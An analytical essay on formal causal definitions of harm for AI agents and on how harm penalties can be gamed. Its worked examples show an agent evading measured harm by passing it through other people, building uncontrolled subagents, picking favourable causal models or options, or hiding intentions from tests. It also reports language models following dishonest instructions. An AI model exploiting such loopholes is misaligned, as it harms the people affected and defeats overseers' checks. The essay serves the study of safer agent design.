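A modeller could also shrink the probabilities by adding irrelevant detail. Suppose a device has a one-in-1,000 chance of injuring its owner. If the model also specifies which of 2,000 equally likely serial numbers the device has, the context in which the injury occurs becomes 2,000 contexts, each with a probability of one in 2 million. Each now has a weight of zero, so the injury adds nothing to the calculated harm. We could prevent this by merging contexts with the same harm before applying the weights, but slightly different injuries would still count separately.

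Beckers and colleagues use the same weights to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Many people think one premature death is worse than 5 million headaches, that 5 million headaches are worse than 5 million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that those risks are worse than one death. These judgments seem to form a cycle, but Beckers and colleagues argue that they don't, because people picture different risks in the last two comparisons. On their account, people treat the familiar risk of driving to buy headache medicine as zero but exaggerate the risk from poisonous gas.

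This may describe well how people judge, and Beckers and colleagues suspect that it may sometimes be reasonable to accept more risk from activities that are part of normal life. But both risks involve five expected deaths. An agent penalized by weighted harm would have a reason to impose its risks through driving, shopping and other everyday activities.

### A budget for harm

A designer could keep a running total of harm and stop the agent when the total reaches a limit. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual, uses this approach. A release has privacy loss $\epsilon$ if including or leaving out one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$. The losses add up, so two releases with losses of 0.1 and 0.2 have a combined loss of at most 0.3. Nobody can avoid the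 limit by asking for the same information in small pieces.

The inequality at the start of this section gives harm the same property. If we measure the harm of each step against what would have happened had the agent stopped just before it, the harms of the steps add up to at least the harm of the whole plan. A limit on their total therefore also limits the harm of the plan.

The same reasoning applies to the share of patients harmed. In the tuberculosis example, anyone who is worse off with weak antibiotics than with no treatment must have been harmed by at least one of the two switches. The shares harmed by each switch therefore add up to at least two thirds, so a budget of 60% would stop the agent before the second switch.

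A budget also works for risk, since the chance of at least one loss is never more than the sum of the individual chances. With a budget of 5%, the agent could take at most 50 risks of 0.1% each.

The comparison with privacy has limits. An organisation that publishes statistics adds the random noise itself, so it can calculate $\epsilon$ exactly. An agent has to estimate harm with a causal model, and if the model underestimates each harm by half, the agent can do twice as much harm as the budget allows. Definition 3 also counts chance differences between two futures as harm, so a cautious agent could use up its budget on trivial actions. A designer might then exempt small amounts, but that would allow the 50-cent theft again.

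An organisation can stop publishing when its privacy budget runs out, but an agent that stops acting may leave people worse off. Suppose treatment 2 is the only one available and the agent has a harm budget of 10. At an expected harm of 0.1 per patient, it can treat 100 people. Everyone else then goes untreated, and more of them die. If the budget renews every month, the agent can keep treating people, but it can also cause a harm of 10 every month for as long as it runs. And if good deeds restored the budget, the agent could offset selling a customer's address by correcting her bill.

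A budget's effect also depends on whether it applies to each customer, each agent or all agents together. If each customer has an allowance of 1 dollar, the agent can still take 50 cents from a million people. A total budget of 10,000 dollars would prevent that but let the agent take all 10,000 from one person. A designer could set both limits, but they would cover only one agent. Twenty companies' agents could each take a dollar from the same customer, and an agent that could start copies of itself would get a new budget with each copy.

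The obvious remedy is to keep one account of harm per customer, shared by every agent that deals with her. The companies would have to report their agents' harms honestly and agree on how to measure them. They would also compete for the same allowance. If a shopping agent used it up on small fees in January, a hospital's agent could not offer her a slightly risky operation in March, however much she needed it.

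## Can harm be passed through other people or other agents?

An account of harm shared by several agents has to charge each loss to somebody, and this is difficult when the agent that starts the trouble leaves the last step to someone else. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with path-specific harm, which counts an action's effects along some causal paths and ignores the rest. Their robbery example, mentioned earlier, shows how it works. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The model has three variables:

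- $A=1$ if Alice robs Bob.
- $E=1$ if Eve robs him, which she does only if Alice doesn't, so $E=1-A$.
- $B=1$ if Bob still has his clubs, which requires $A=0$ and $E=0$.

Bob's utility is $B$, and Alice's default is to leave him alone. To find the total harm, we set $A=0$ and run all the equations. Eve then robs Bob, so he has no clubs whether or not Alice leaves him alone, and the total harm is zero.

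For the path-specific version, we choose a set $g$ of arrows in the causal graph. When we rerun the model with the default action, the arrows in $g$ carry the new values, and every other arrow carries the value from what actually happened. If we call the altered model $\mathcal M_g$, the harm is

$$h_g=\int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a,\mathcal M_g}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U_{\text{default}}-U_{\text{actual}}\}$$

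Here we leave out the arrow from Alice to Eve. Eve's equation still receives $A=1$, so she stays away. Bob's equation receives $A=0$, so he keeps his clubs, and the harm is 1. Richens and colleagues recommend this setting when we want to know how harmful an action is apart from what it leads other agents to do.

### Robbing Bob and getting him robbed

Now suppose that Alice never touches the clubs but persuades Eve, who would otherwise have stayed at home, to steal them. (This variation and the other cases below without a named source are invented, and their scores follow from the published definitions.) Let $A=1$ now mean that Alice persuades Eve. The equations are $E=A$ and $B=1-E$.

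If we set $A=0$ and let all the effects follow, Eve stays at home and Bob keeps his clubs, so the total harm is 1. But if we leave out the arrow from Alice to Eve, Eve robs Bob whatever Alice does, and the harm is 0. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in both the robbery story and the persuasion story, but total harm misses the harm in the first, and the path-specific setting that fixes this misses the harm in the second.

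Richens and colleagues let whoever applies the measure choose the paths, as they do with the default, so the designer of a harm penalty again has to choose in advance. Suppose an agent gains 1 if Bob loses his clubs, and $\lambda=2$. If the penalty uses total harm, persuading Eve scores 1 − 2 = −1, but robbing Bob just before another thief does scores 1, so the agent learns to look for victims who are about to be robbed. If the penalty leaves out paths through other people, the scores swap and the agent learns to find an accomplice.

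A designer could use whichever setting gives more harm. That works for both stories, but not if a third thief, Frank, would have robbed Bob had Eve stayed at home. Then the total harm of persuading Eve is zero, because Frank would have taken the clubs anyway. The harm is also zero if we leave out everything that passes through other people. To get a harm of 1, we have to keep the path through Eve and leave out the one through Frank.

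We could go further and take the largest harm over every possible choice of paths. This detects Alice's harm in all three stories, but it also detects harm in nearly every other case. Suppose an agent persuades a man with a toothache to see a dentist. One choice of paths includes the visit's effect on the pain of drilling but leaves out its effect on the toothache. The man's visit is then compared with a case where he avoids the drilling and his tooth is fine anyway, so the agent counts as having harmed him.

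### Advice, persuasion and half-truths

An AI system that talks to people doesn't need a third party like Eve, because the person who loses out can take the last step herself. Suppose an agent sends customers a message recommending a bad investment fund, and everyone who invests loses 50 pounds. In a trial, 30% of customers invest after getting the message and 10% invest without it.

The total harm counts customers who bought because of the message. If the message deterred nobody, these customers are 20% of all customers. If it deterred everyone who would otherwise have bought, they are 30%. The expected harm is therefore between 10 and 15 pounds per customer, and the trial can't narrow that range. But if we leave out the path through the customer's own decision, the harm is zero, however misleading the message was.

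Designers have a respectable reason to leave out that path. If an agent accurately answers a man's questions about motorcycles, and he buys one and breaks his leg, it seems wrong to blame the agent for the injury. A designer who wants the system to respect people's choices might therefore stop counting effects that pass through those choices, and the fund would benefit from the same exemption.

Selective disclosure again raises the problem of choosing a default. Suppose the fund has a large exit fee and the agent doesn't mention it. If the default is to say nothing, the agent does no harm to a customer who had already decided to buy, even if one sentence about the fee would have stopped her. If the default is full disclosure, the harm is 50 pounds. The agent could then mention the fee on page 40 of an attachment, so the designer also has to specify how prominent a disclosure must be.

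### Too many causes

A test of causation might work better than a fixed choice of paths. The but-for test gives the same answers as total harm in Alice's stories. The definition of actual cause that Beckers and colleagues use does better, because it lets us hold fixed that Eve stays home when Alice robs Bob, and that Frank stays home when Alice persuades Eve.

But the test also picks out people whom nobody would accuse. Suppose Eve asks a map service for directions to Bob's street, and she couldn't have found him otherwise. If the service had not answered, Bob would still have his clubs. If the default utility is that of Bob having his clubs, then by this test the map service harmed him.

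| Story | Total harm | Harm without paths through others | Actual cause? | Ordinary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob just before Eve would | 0 | 1 | Yes | Harm |
| Alice persuades Eve to rob Bob | 1 | 0 | Yes | Harm |
| Alice persuades Eve, but Frank would have robbed Bob | 0 | 0 | Yes | Harm |
| A map service gives Eve directions | 1 | 0 | Yes | No harm by the service |

In common-law systems, courts shorten the list of causes by holding that a free, deliberate and informed act by another adult, called an intervening act, usually breaks the chain of causation. This rule clears the map service, because Eve chose to rob Bob. By itself, it would also clear Alice when she persuades Eve, but criminal law has separate rules for people who encourage or assist a crime, and those rules depend on what the helper knew or intended.

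A harm formula that leaves out paths through other people follows the legal rule about intervening acts but omits the rules about accomplices and the exceptions for people who are deceived, threatened or too young to understand. To include those exceptions, a designer would need a formal test of whether the customer who bought the fund was informed.

### What intention adds

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) distinguishes causing an outcome from being to blame for it and from intending it. Its degree of blameworthiness starts from how much the action raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative. If Alice believes that her persuasion raises Eve's chance of robbing Bob from 10% to 70%, the figure is 0.6. But if Alice robs Bob herself, sure that Eve would otherwise do it, the figure is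 zero because Bob would lose his clubs either way, so blameworthiness fails to count this robbery, as total harm does.

The problem is worse when a group causes the harm. In the paper's example, several fishermen all overfish and the stocks collapse. If each expected the others to overfish anyway, none has much individual blame, although as a group they could have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting and leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members. Similarly, if twenty agents spread the same false rumour about a bank, each could argue that the other nineteen would have spread it anyway.

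The measure also reduces blame when the alternative would have been costly for the agent. It multiplies blame by $(N-c)/N$, where $c$ is the extra cost of the alternative and a larger $N$ gives costs less weight. The modeller partly decides which costs to include. If Alice's employer listed a lost commission of 5 as a cost and set $N$ at 10, her blame for persuading Eve would fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

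Their test for intention asks whether the agent would still have acted if the outcome had been going to happen anyway. Let $a$ be what the agent did, $a'$ an alternative and $O$ the variables we are asking about. The agent intended to affect $O$ if

$$\mathbb E[u(a)]\;\le\;\mathbb E[u(a')\text{ with }O\text{ fixed at the values }a\text{ would give it}]$$

and no smaller set of variables would satisfy the inequality. (If the agent acted for several reasons together, $O$ can be part of a larger set that does.) Here $u$ is the agent's own utility, not Bob's.

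Suppose Alice is playing against Bob in a tournament and gains 5 if he has no clubs. Persuading Eve to rob him costs Alice 1, leaving her with 4. If Eve were going to rob Bob anyway, Alice would get 5 by doing nothing, so she persuades Eve only to bring about the robbery and therefore intends it. Now suppose Alice doesn't care about the tournament, and Eve pays her 5 in advance for telling her when Bob will be out. Selling the information also leaves Alice with 4, but if she keeps quiet and Eve robs Bob anyway, she gets nothing. She therefore intends to be paid but does not intend the robbery, even if she knows it will happen.

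Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intended to collect the money but not to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if something else had been about to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues deliberately capture only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent would also cover side effects the agent was almost certain would happen.

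Their version fixes a fault in the earlier paper, which allowed an agent to intend an outcome it couldn't influence. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. So when the agent's model is correct, requiring intention as well as actual causation can rule out harms but can't add any. With this requirement, the map service no longer counts as causing harm, but neither does the Alice who sells information.

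Intention might still help us choose the paths: we could leave out an effect on another person's decision unless the agent intended it. This rule gives the right answer, a harm of 1, in both original stories. When Alice robs Bob just before Eve would, she wants the clubs and would rob him even if she knew that Eve would stay away. She doesn't intend the effect on Eve's decision, so we leave out the path through Eve. When Alice persuades Eve in order to win the tournament, she does intend Eve's decision, so we keep the path.

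A rule that counts other people's decisions only if the agent intends them fails when the agent profits from something other than the victim's loss, as commercial agents usually do. If an agent earns a fee for each message it sends about a bad fund, whether or not anybody buys, it doesn't intend the customers' decisions. The rule therefore leaves those decisions out and measures no harm.

An agent can also avoid intending a harm by not learning that its actions would cause it. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from philosophy, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, an agent that sells information but never predicts what buyers will do with it can't intend the results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest judging blame by the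 beliefs the agent ought to have had, such as those a doctor would have after reading a drug's warnings. That would catch wilful ignorance, but somebody has to decide what the agent ought to have found out.

Intention also depends on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who can save two people but ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep his shoes clean, or do nothing. If he saves one and we compare this only with doing nothing, he intended to save a life but not to protect his shoes. We detect his concern for his shoes only if we include the option of saving two. A designer who left that option out of the comparison would miss a bad motive, just as a low default can hide harm.

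Even with a good definition, we would still need to find out what an AI system intends. Ward and colleagues suggest fixing an outcome and checking whether the system changes its behaviour. They told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It dropped hints about a yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. When the user said "apple", it kept hinting. So by their test, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

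The test can also indicate an intention that isn't there. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. On a naive reading of the test, GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches their definition of intention if the agent always acts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. A system that recognised the test could hide an intention by behaving the same way in both conditions.

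### Removing the incentive and the penalty

Instead of asking afterwards what an agent intended, a designer can try to remove its reason for influencing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for what they call delicate state, meaning parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. They score each action as if the delicate state $Z$ had developed as it would have under a default action $\bar a$:

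$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow later. The agent can still affect $Z$, but doing so can't improve its score.

In the simplest experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective treats his position as fixed, so pushing him gains it nothing and it takes the long path. But if he ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path.

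Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommendation system with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Treating preferences as delicate slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the system recommended articles at random. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning the agent is unlikely to damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say this is hard to prove.

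*Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, contrasts path-specific objectives with side-effect penalties, which it calls impact measures: "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence". An agent with a side-effect penalty may stop a user from developing new interests, since that would be a change. An agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to do this, but it also has no reason to avoid trapping the user in an echo chamber.

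This becomes a loophole if we apply the method to a harm-penalized utility. Suppose a news site pays an agent 1 pound for each alarming headline it forwards, and one headline frightens a customer into selling her savings at a loss of 5 pounds. With $\lambda=1$ and the total harm, forwarding it scores 1 − 5 = −4. But suppose the designer has marked her financial decisions as delicate, to stop the agent from manipulating them. The score is then calculated as if she decided as she would have without the headline. In that calculation she doesn't sell, so the harm is zero and forwarding the headline scores 1, however large $\lambda$ is.

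The designer could use the path-specific objective for the agent's profit and the total harm for the penalty. The agent would then gain nothing by steering the customer's decisions but would still be penalized for losses that came through them, so it wouldn't forward the headline. This seems better than using either method for both, but it still wouldn't account for the robbery that Eve was about to commit. It also gives the agent a new reason to influence the customer. After selling her address, it could talk her into a cheaper phone contract so that she ended up no worse off overall.

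### An agent that builds another agent

An agent may be able to build another agent to help it cause harm. Stuart Armstrong developed this argument against side-effect penalties such as attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in an agent's own ability to pursue auxiliary goals.

His example is a robot in a gridworld. It earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty is based on how quickly the robot itself could get a robot onto a red button. If the red button is $n$ moves away, the robot's ability is $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The robot starts eight moves away, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its ability is 0.43.

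Suppose the baseline is inaction from the current step. The robot assembles a second robot, which Armstrong calls a subagent, from parts it finds. It programs the subagent to wait for two turns and then do whatever serves the first robot's goals. Throughout the construction, the first robot could still have walked straight to the red button in the same time, so its ability never changes and it incurs no penalty. From then on it does nothing, which matches the baseline exactly, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

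If the baseline is inaction from the start, the robot is penalised for coming within eight moves of the red button. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so to avoid the penalty the robot would have to take a 28-move detour, which reduces the reward to $0.9^{28}=0.05$. A subagent could take the short route in nine moves. If building the subagent took five turns, the reward would be $0.9^{14}=0.23$, and the penalty would still be zero because the robot itself hadn't moved any closer to the red button.

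This works only if the first robot can't give the subagent orders. If it could send the subagent to the red button, its own ability would rise as the subagent approached. The penalty therefore rewards the robot for building a machine it doesn't control. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, the subagent can also hold its maker's ability steady by promising to respond to a request. The maker never sends the request, but the penalty depends on whether it could.

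A harm measure is less exposed, because it tracks people's welfare instead of the agent's abilities. Suppose an agent wants 10 pounds of a customer's credit, with $\lambda=2$. It can take the credit itself, or build a subagent that takes the credit and passes it on. Its score is its profit minus $2h$:

| How we measure harm | Agent takes the credit | Subagent takes the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm of the whole plan | −10 | −10 |
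| Immediate harm of each step, compared with doing nothing | −10 | 10 |
| Whole plan, without paths through other agents | −10 | 10 |

Scoring the immediate harm of each step fails for the same reason as in the gridworld. Building the subagent harms nobody at the time, and the agent does nothing afterwards. Simulating the future at each step would fix this if the model could predict the subagent. But suppose the agent knows that the subagent will take the credit, while the model used to calculate the penalty assigns this a probability of only 1%. The expected harm is then 0.1, and building the subagent scores 9.8.

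Even a perfect model doesn't help if we leave out paths through other agents. An obvious fix is to attribute a subagent's acts to its maker by counting every path through something the agent built. This restores the score of −10, but it requires us to define what counts as a subagent. Armstrong points out that a robot following its program obeys the laws of physics, just as a boulder rolling downhill does. This difficulty is minor for a harm measure, since we can hold the agent responsible for harm done by boulders too.

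The repair is weaker when the agent uses something it didn't build. It could rewrite the instructions of another company's agent, pay that agent for a service, or write half the code for a program that a second agent finishes. If we held the agent responsible for harm done through every machine it had influenced, that would include a fraud somebody committed with a spreadsheet it once corrected. Limiting its responsibility to machines under its control would give it the same reason to give up control that Armstrong's robot had.

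We could instead count every path except those that run through a person's free and informed choice. An agent would then gain nothing by building, hiring or reprogramming machines to cause the harm. It could still avoid the measure by hiring a person, because that person's decision would count as an intervening act.

### When people delegate to machines

People can pass harm through machines too. In experiments reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out, for example when they could set the machine a general goal or choose the data it learned from. This happened whether they chose to delegate or had to.

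One of the studies used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers quickly and accurately, then reported their earnings. A 35% tax on the reported amount went to the Red Cross, so someone who earned $10 would keep $6.50 after an honest report and all $10 after reporting nothing. The researchers compared how language models and 869 people, matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, carried out instructions to report honestly, cheat partly or cheat fully.

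Across the experiments with language models, machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The difference in how often people asked them to cheat was smaller, and people didn't always ask machines more. Newer models may refuse more often. But if a designer estimated the harm of an instruction from how human clerks had handled it, the estimate would be too low for a machine that obeyed, because some of the clerks would have refused.

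The tax game also shows how a definition can attribute a loss to no one. Suppose a participant who earned $10 tells a machine to maximise her income, and it reports no earnings, so the Red Cross loses $3.50. If we leave out paths through other agents' decisions, her instruction counts as harmless, because the machine decided what to report. If the machine's default is to follow instructions, its report counts as harmless too.

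If honest reporting were the machine's default, the machine would be held responsible for the full 3.50. The closest equivalent in the experiments was an explicit prohibition on cheating in that particular task. Köbis and colleagues found that such prohibitions made the machines follow dishonest instructions less often, but usually didn't stop them completely.

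## Can the choice of causal model or utility function hide harm?

It is easy to work out what the Red Cross lost in the tax game, because we know the tax rate and what an honest report would have contained. When an agent treats patients or drives a car, somebody has to build a model of what would otherwise have happened, list the options the agent had, and decide how much each outcome matters to the person affected. An agent that supplies any of these inputs, or influences whoever does, can lower its measured harm without treating anyone better. (The cases below without a named source are invented, and their scores follow from the published definitions.)

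### What a trial leaves open

Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, as in the two-treatment example. Let $h$ be the share of patients whom the treatment kills, meaning those who die after it but would have lived without it. The survival rates then determine the other three groups:

| | Survives if treated | Dies if treated |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives untreated** | $0.5-h$ | $h$ |
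| **Dies untreated** | $0.3+h$ | $0.2-h$ |

None of these shares can be negative. The top right cell therefore requires $h$ to be at least 0, and the bottom right cell requires it to be at most 0.2. Every value in between gives a model that fits the trial perfectly. A larger trial would measure the survival rates more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow this range. In general, if $p_0$ is the survival rate without treatment and $p_1$ the rate with it,

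$$\max\{0,\;p_0-p_1\}\;\le\;h\;\le\;\min\{p_0,\;1-p_1\}$$

We know even less about a particular patient. If she died after treatment, the probability that she would have lived without it is $h/0.2$, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

A modeller has to add an assumption to get a single figure. Richens and colleagues describe independence, which gave treatment 2 its harm of 0.1, as a standard assumption in clinical trials. They also mention monotonicity, which here would mean that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so $h$ would be zero by assumption.

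Suppose an agent earns a fee for each patient it treats, and its designer lets it treat only if the harm-penalized utility is higher with treatment than without. At $\lambda=4$, treating scores $0.8-4h$ and not treating scores 0.5, so the agent may treat only if $h$ is below 0.075. Treating scores 0.4 under independence, so it is ruled out, but 0.8 under monotonicity, so it is allowed. The agent can present monotonicity as a technical simplification, and no trial result will contradict it. The auditor we imagined earlier, who corrects every false equation, would catch this only if she could tell which equations were false without relying on trial results.

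The agent can also influence which facts the trial records. Suppose half the patients carry a genetic marker, and the survival rates are as follows:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 90% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 100% |
| All patients | 50% | 80% |

Applying the formula to each group, we find that the treatment kills between 30% and 40% of carriers and nobody else. So $h$ is between 0.15 and 0.2 across all patients, and monotonicity is false. But if the agent designs the trial and leaves out the test for the marker, we see only the bottom row. The range is then 0 to 0.2 again, and the agent can go back to claiming that the treatment kills nobody.

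### What an agent's conduct reveals

If an agent has its own causal model, perhaps we could infer from its conduct how much harm it expects to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, investigates how far this is possible. The paper assumes that an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility in its own structural causal model. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the distribution of outcomes of each decision it could make. An observer knows these distributions but can't see the model.

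When utility is either 0 or 1, Bellot and colleagues define expected harm, $\Omega$, as Definition 3 does, but average over the agent's own model. In the treatment example, $\Omega$ is the agent's estimate of $h$, and the observer can conclude only that this estimate lies between 0 and 0.2.

The formula printed in their theorem would instead give a range of 0.3 to 0.5. This appears to be a slip, since the formula bounds the share of people who would do well under both decisions. It would also imply that a treatment with an 80% survival rate has a harm of at least 0.6 compared with itself. The proof correctly reduces $\Omega$ to the share who do well only under the baseline, which gives the range of 0 to 0.2.

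Bellot and colleagues conclude that an agent's beliefs about harm can be inferred approximately from data. They get a worse result for counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have fared equally well had she belonged to a different group. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the range for the difference in how she would fare is 1 wide, whatever the agent does. The range for harm is narrower, but still too wide to distinguish an agent that believes its treatment kills nobody from one that believes it kills a fifth of its patients.

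We could learn more from the agent's choices if we knew how much it cared about harm. If we knew its $\lambda$ was 4, we could infer from its decision to treat that it believed $h$ was below 0.075. But an agent with a $\lambda$ of 1 would treat at any value of $h$ up to 0.2. So we can't tell from an agent's decisions alone whether it expects to do little harm or doesn't mind doing a lot.

The assumptions are also demanding. The observer needs to know the outcomes of every decision the agent might make, including any that are too dangerous to try. Bellot and colleagues show how to relax some of the other assumptions, but the resulting ranges are wider. For example, if the agent's beliefs about each survival rate could be wrong by five percentage points, the upper limit on $\Omega$ would rise from 0.2 to 0.25. We can't rule out any decision in a new situation if the agent pursues a proxy for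 the person's utility and we don't know how the two are related, or if the agent learns that its environment has changed and we don't know how it interprets the change.

### Independent models and upper bounds

One precaution is to have someone other than the agent build the model. Independent modellers can't observe $h$ either, but they have no reason to prefer a low estimate. This protection disappears if the agent can choose among them. If five teams estimated $h$ at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, all five models could fit the trial, and the agent would hire the first team. The designer should therefore appoint the modellers and also control what data they receive.

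Richens and colleagues point out that modellers can measure counterfactuals directly in a simulation, because they know the hidden factors and can rerun the same case with a different action. However, the harm measured this way is harm to simulated patients, whose hidden factors someone had to specify.

For more complex outcomes, the model might be a neural network. Richens and colleagues discuss one that takes a brain scan of a patient with multiple sclerosis and generates the scan she would have had without the disease. They suggest estimating the harm of the disease by comparing the quality-adjusted years of life predicted from each scan. Smoking and pollution can also cause brain lesions, so the estimate depends on which lesions the network removes. If a hospital used a similar network to measure the damage from a drug, and the network attributed most of the lesions to smoking, the drug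 would look nearly harmless, and nobody could check the generated scan against a real one.

Another precaution is the upper bound on harm mentioned earlier, which here means setting $h$ at 0.2. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent then never accepts a worse ratio of harm to benefit than $\lambda$ allows. It also gains nothing by favouring a particular model, since the bound depends only on the survival rates. But Treatment 1, which kills nobody in the original example, scores $0.8-0.2\lambda$ under the bound. If $\lambda$ is above 1.5, this is less than the 0.5 for no treatment, so the agent withholds the treatment.

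An agent that analyses the trial data can manipulate the upper bound too. Calculating the bound separately for different kinds of patient is legitimate and often gives a more accurate result, as with the genetic marker. But suppose the agent randomly pairs each treated patient with an untreated one, calculates the bound for each pair, and averages the results. The bound for a pair is 1 if the untreated patient lived and the treated one died, and 0 otherwise. The first case occurs in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of pairs, so the average is 0.1, half the correct bound. To prevent this, the designer could fix the groups before the trial and require them to be large.

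### Who lists the agent's options?

A causal model also has to specify what the agent could have done. Beckers and colleagues show how much can depend on this with an example in which a self-driving car on a highway is on course to hit a stationary car within 8 seconds. The manufacturer's standard allows a driver 10 seconds to take control, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob. He is injured, but less badly than if the cars had collided.

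Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and let the default utility be 1. In the manufacturer's model, the system can either do nothing or steer into the fence. Bob's utility is below the default, so H1 holds. For H2, we hold fixed that the cars didn't collide and suppose that the system did nothing. Bob is then uninjured, so steering into the fence harmed him. But if we hold nothing fixed, doing nothing leads to the collision, which is worse for him. H3 therefore fails, and the system didn't strictly harm him.

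Bob replies that if the system had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back. If we add this as a third option and he is right about his driving, his utility under it is 1 with nothing held fixed. H3 now holds, and steering into the fence strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues want to state precisely what the two sides disagree about, without trying to settle the dispute.

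The manufacturer could also win the argument by including the third option but assuming that Bob would have reacted too slowly and hit the other car. His utility under that option would then be 0, so there would again be no strict harm. The crash doesn't show how quickly he would have reacted, because nobody alerted him. If the manufacturer forbids the system to cause strict harm, a model in which drivers are slow and clumsy makes that rule easier to satisfy.

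The options also depend on when the model starts. Driving more slowly a minute earlier might have let the system brake in time, but a model that covers only the last eight seconds leaves out that option.

In another example from Beckers and colleagues, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, but he could also have left Batman alone. They include all three options and conclude that he harmed Batman. If they had included only spraying one eye and spraying both, there would be no harm, strict or otherwise, because the only alternative was worse. A billing agent could exploit this if its software offered only a 50-pound or a 100-pound penalty charge, because the 50-pound charge would then count as harmless.

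An operator may also argue that some alternatives should be left out of the comparison. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose system for finding brain tumours is more accurate than human doctors overall. The system misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. Her family compares what happened with the diagnosis a doctor would probably have made. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under that policy. If we accept this, the hospital can adopt a policy that is good on average and then dismiss complaints about any death that follows from it.

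Listing every physically possible action would make nearly every injury count as strict harm, because some perfectly timed manoeuvre would have prevented almost any accident. A better rule might be to let the operator propose a list and let a regulator add any option a competent operator would have had. The regulator would then need a standard of competence from outside the causal model.

### One model, two verdicts

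People who agree on the equations, the options and the utilities may still need more information to decide whether there was harm. Richens and colleagues show this with two stories that have the same causal model.

In the first story, Bob has 2 dollars. Alice, a thief, notices that Eve is about to steal both, so she steals 1 dollar first. Eve can't rob Bob once somebody else has, so he keeps the other dollar. In the second story, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice can't reach them, but she has a clear shot at Bob and kills him painlessly before Eve can start.

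In both stories, let Bob's utility be 2 if both women leave him alone, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if only Eve does. Total harm is zero, because without Alice he would have had 0 instead of 1. To find the direct harm, we leave out Alice's effect on Eve. Bob would then have had 2, so the harm is 1. The definition of Beckers and colleagues doesn't separate the stories either, if we apply it with the same default utility of 2 in both:

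| Measure | Robbery | Shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 0 | 0 |
| Harm without Alice's effect on Eve | 1 | 1 |
| Harm, by Beckers and colleagues' definition | Yes | Yes |
| Strict harm, by the same definition | No | No |
| Common intuition | Harm | No harm |

Richens and colleagues conclude that we need the direct harm for the robbery and the total harm for the shooting, and that choosing either measure in advance would give the wrong answer in one of the stories. They use total harm for the shooting because Alice fired to save Bob from torture, but the model's equations describe what she does and not why.

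An agent can exploit this by presenting a theft as a rescue. Suppose a bank's security agent learns that a fraudster is about to take 200 pounds from a customer. The agent could block the fraudster for free, but instead it moves 100 pounds from the customer's account to its operator's and calls this a protection fee. The transfer happens to trigger a freeze that stops the fraud. If the designer uses total harm because the agent's job is to prevent worse losses, the fee counts as harmless. To detect the harm, the designer would have to include blocking the fraudster for free among the agent's options and use it as the default.

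### Can the modeller tailor the result?

Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose causal paths, and that this lets a modeller "tailor the results obtained". They think anyone who uses paths needs a more principled way to choose them.

An agent that can choose which of a causal graph's 10 arrows to include has 1,024 options, each with its own measure of harm. If it left out every arrow, its calculated harm would always be zero, because nothing it did would affect anyone in the model.

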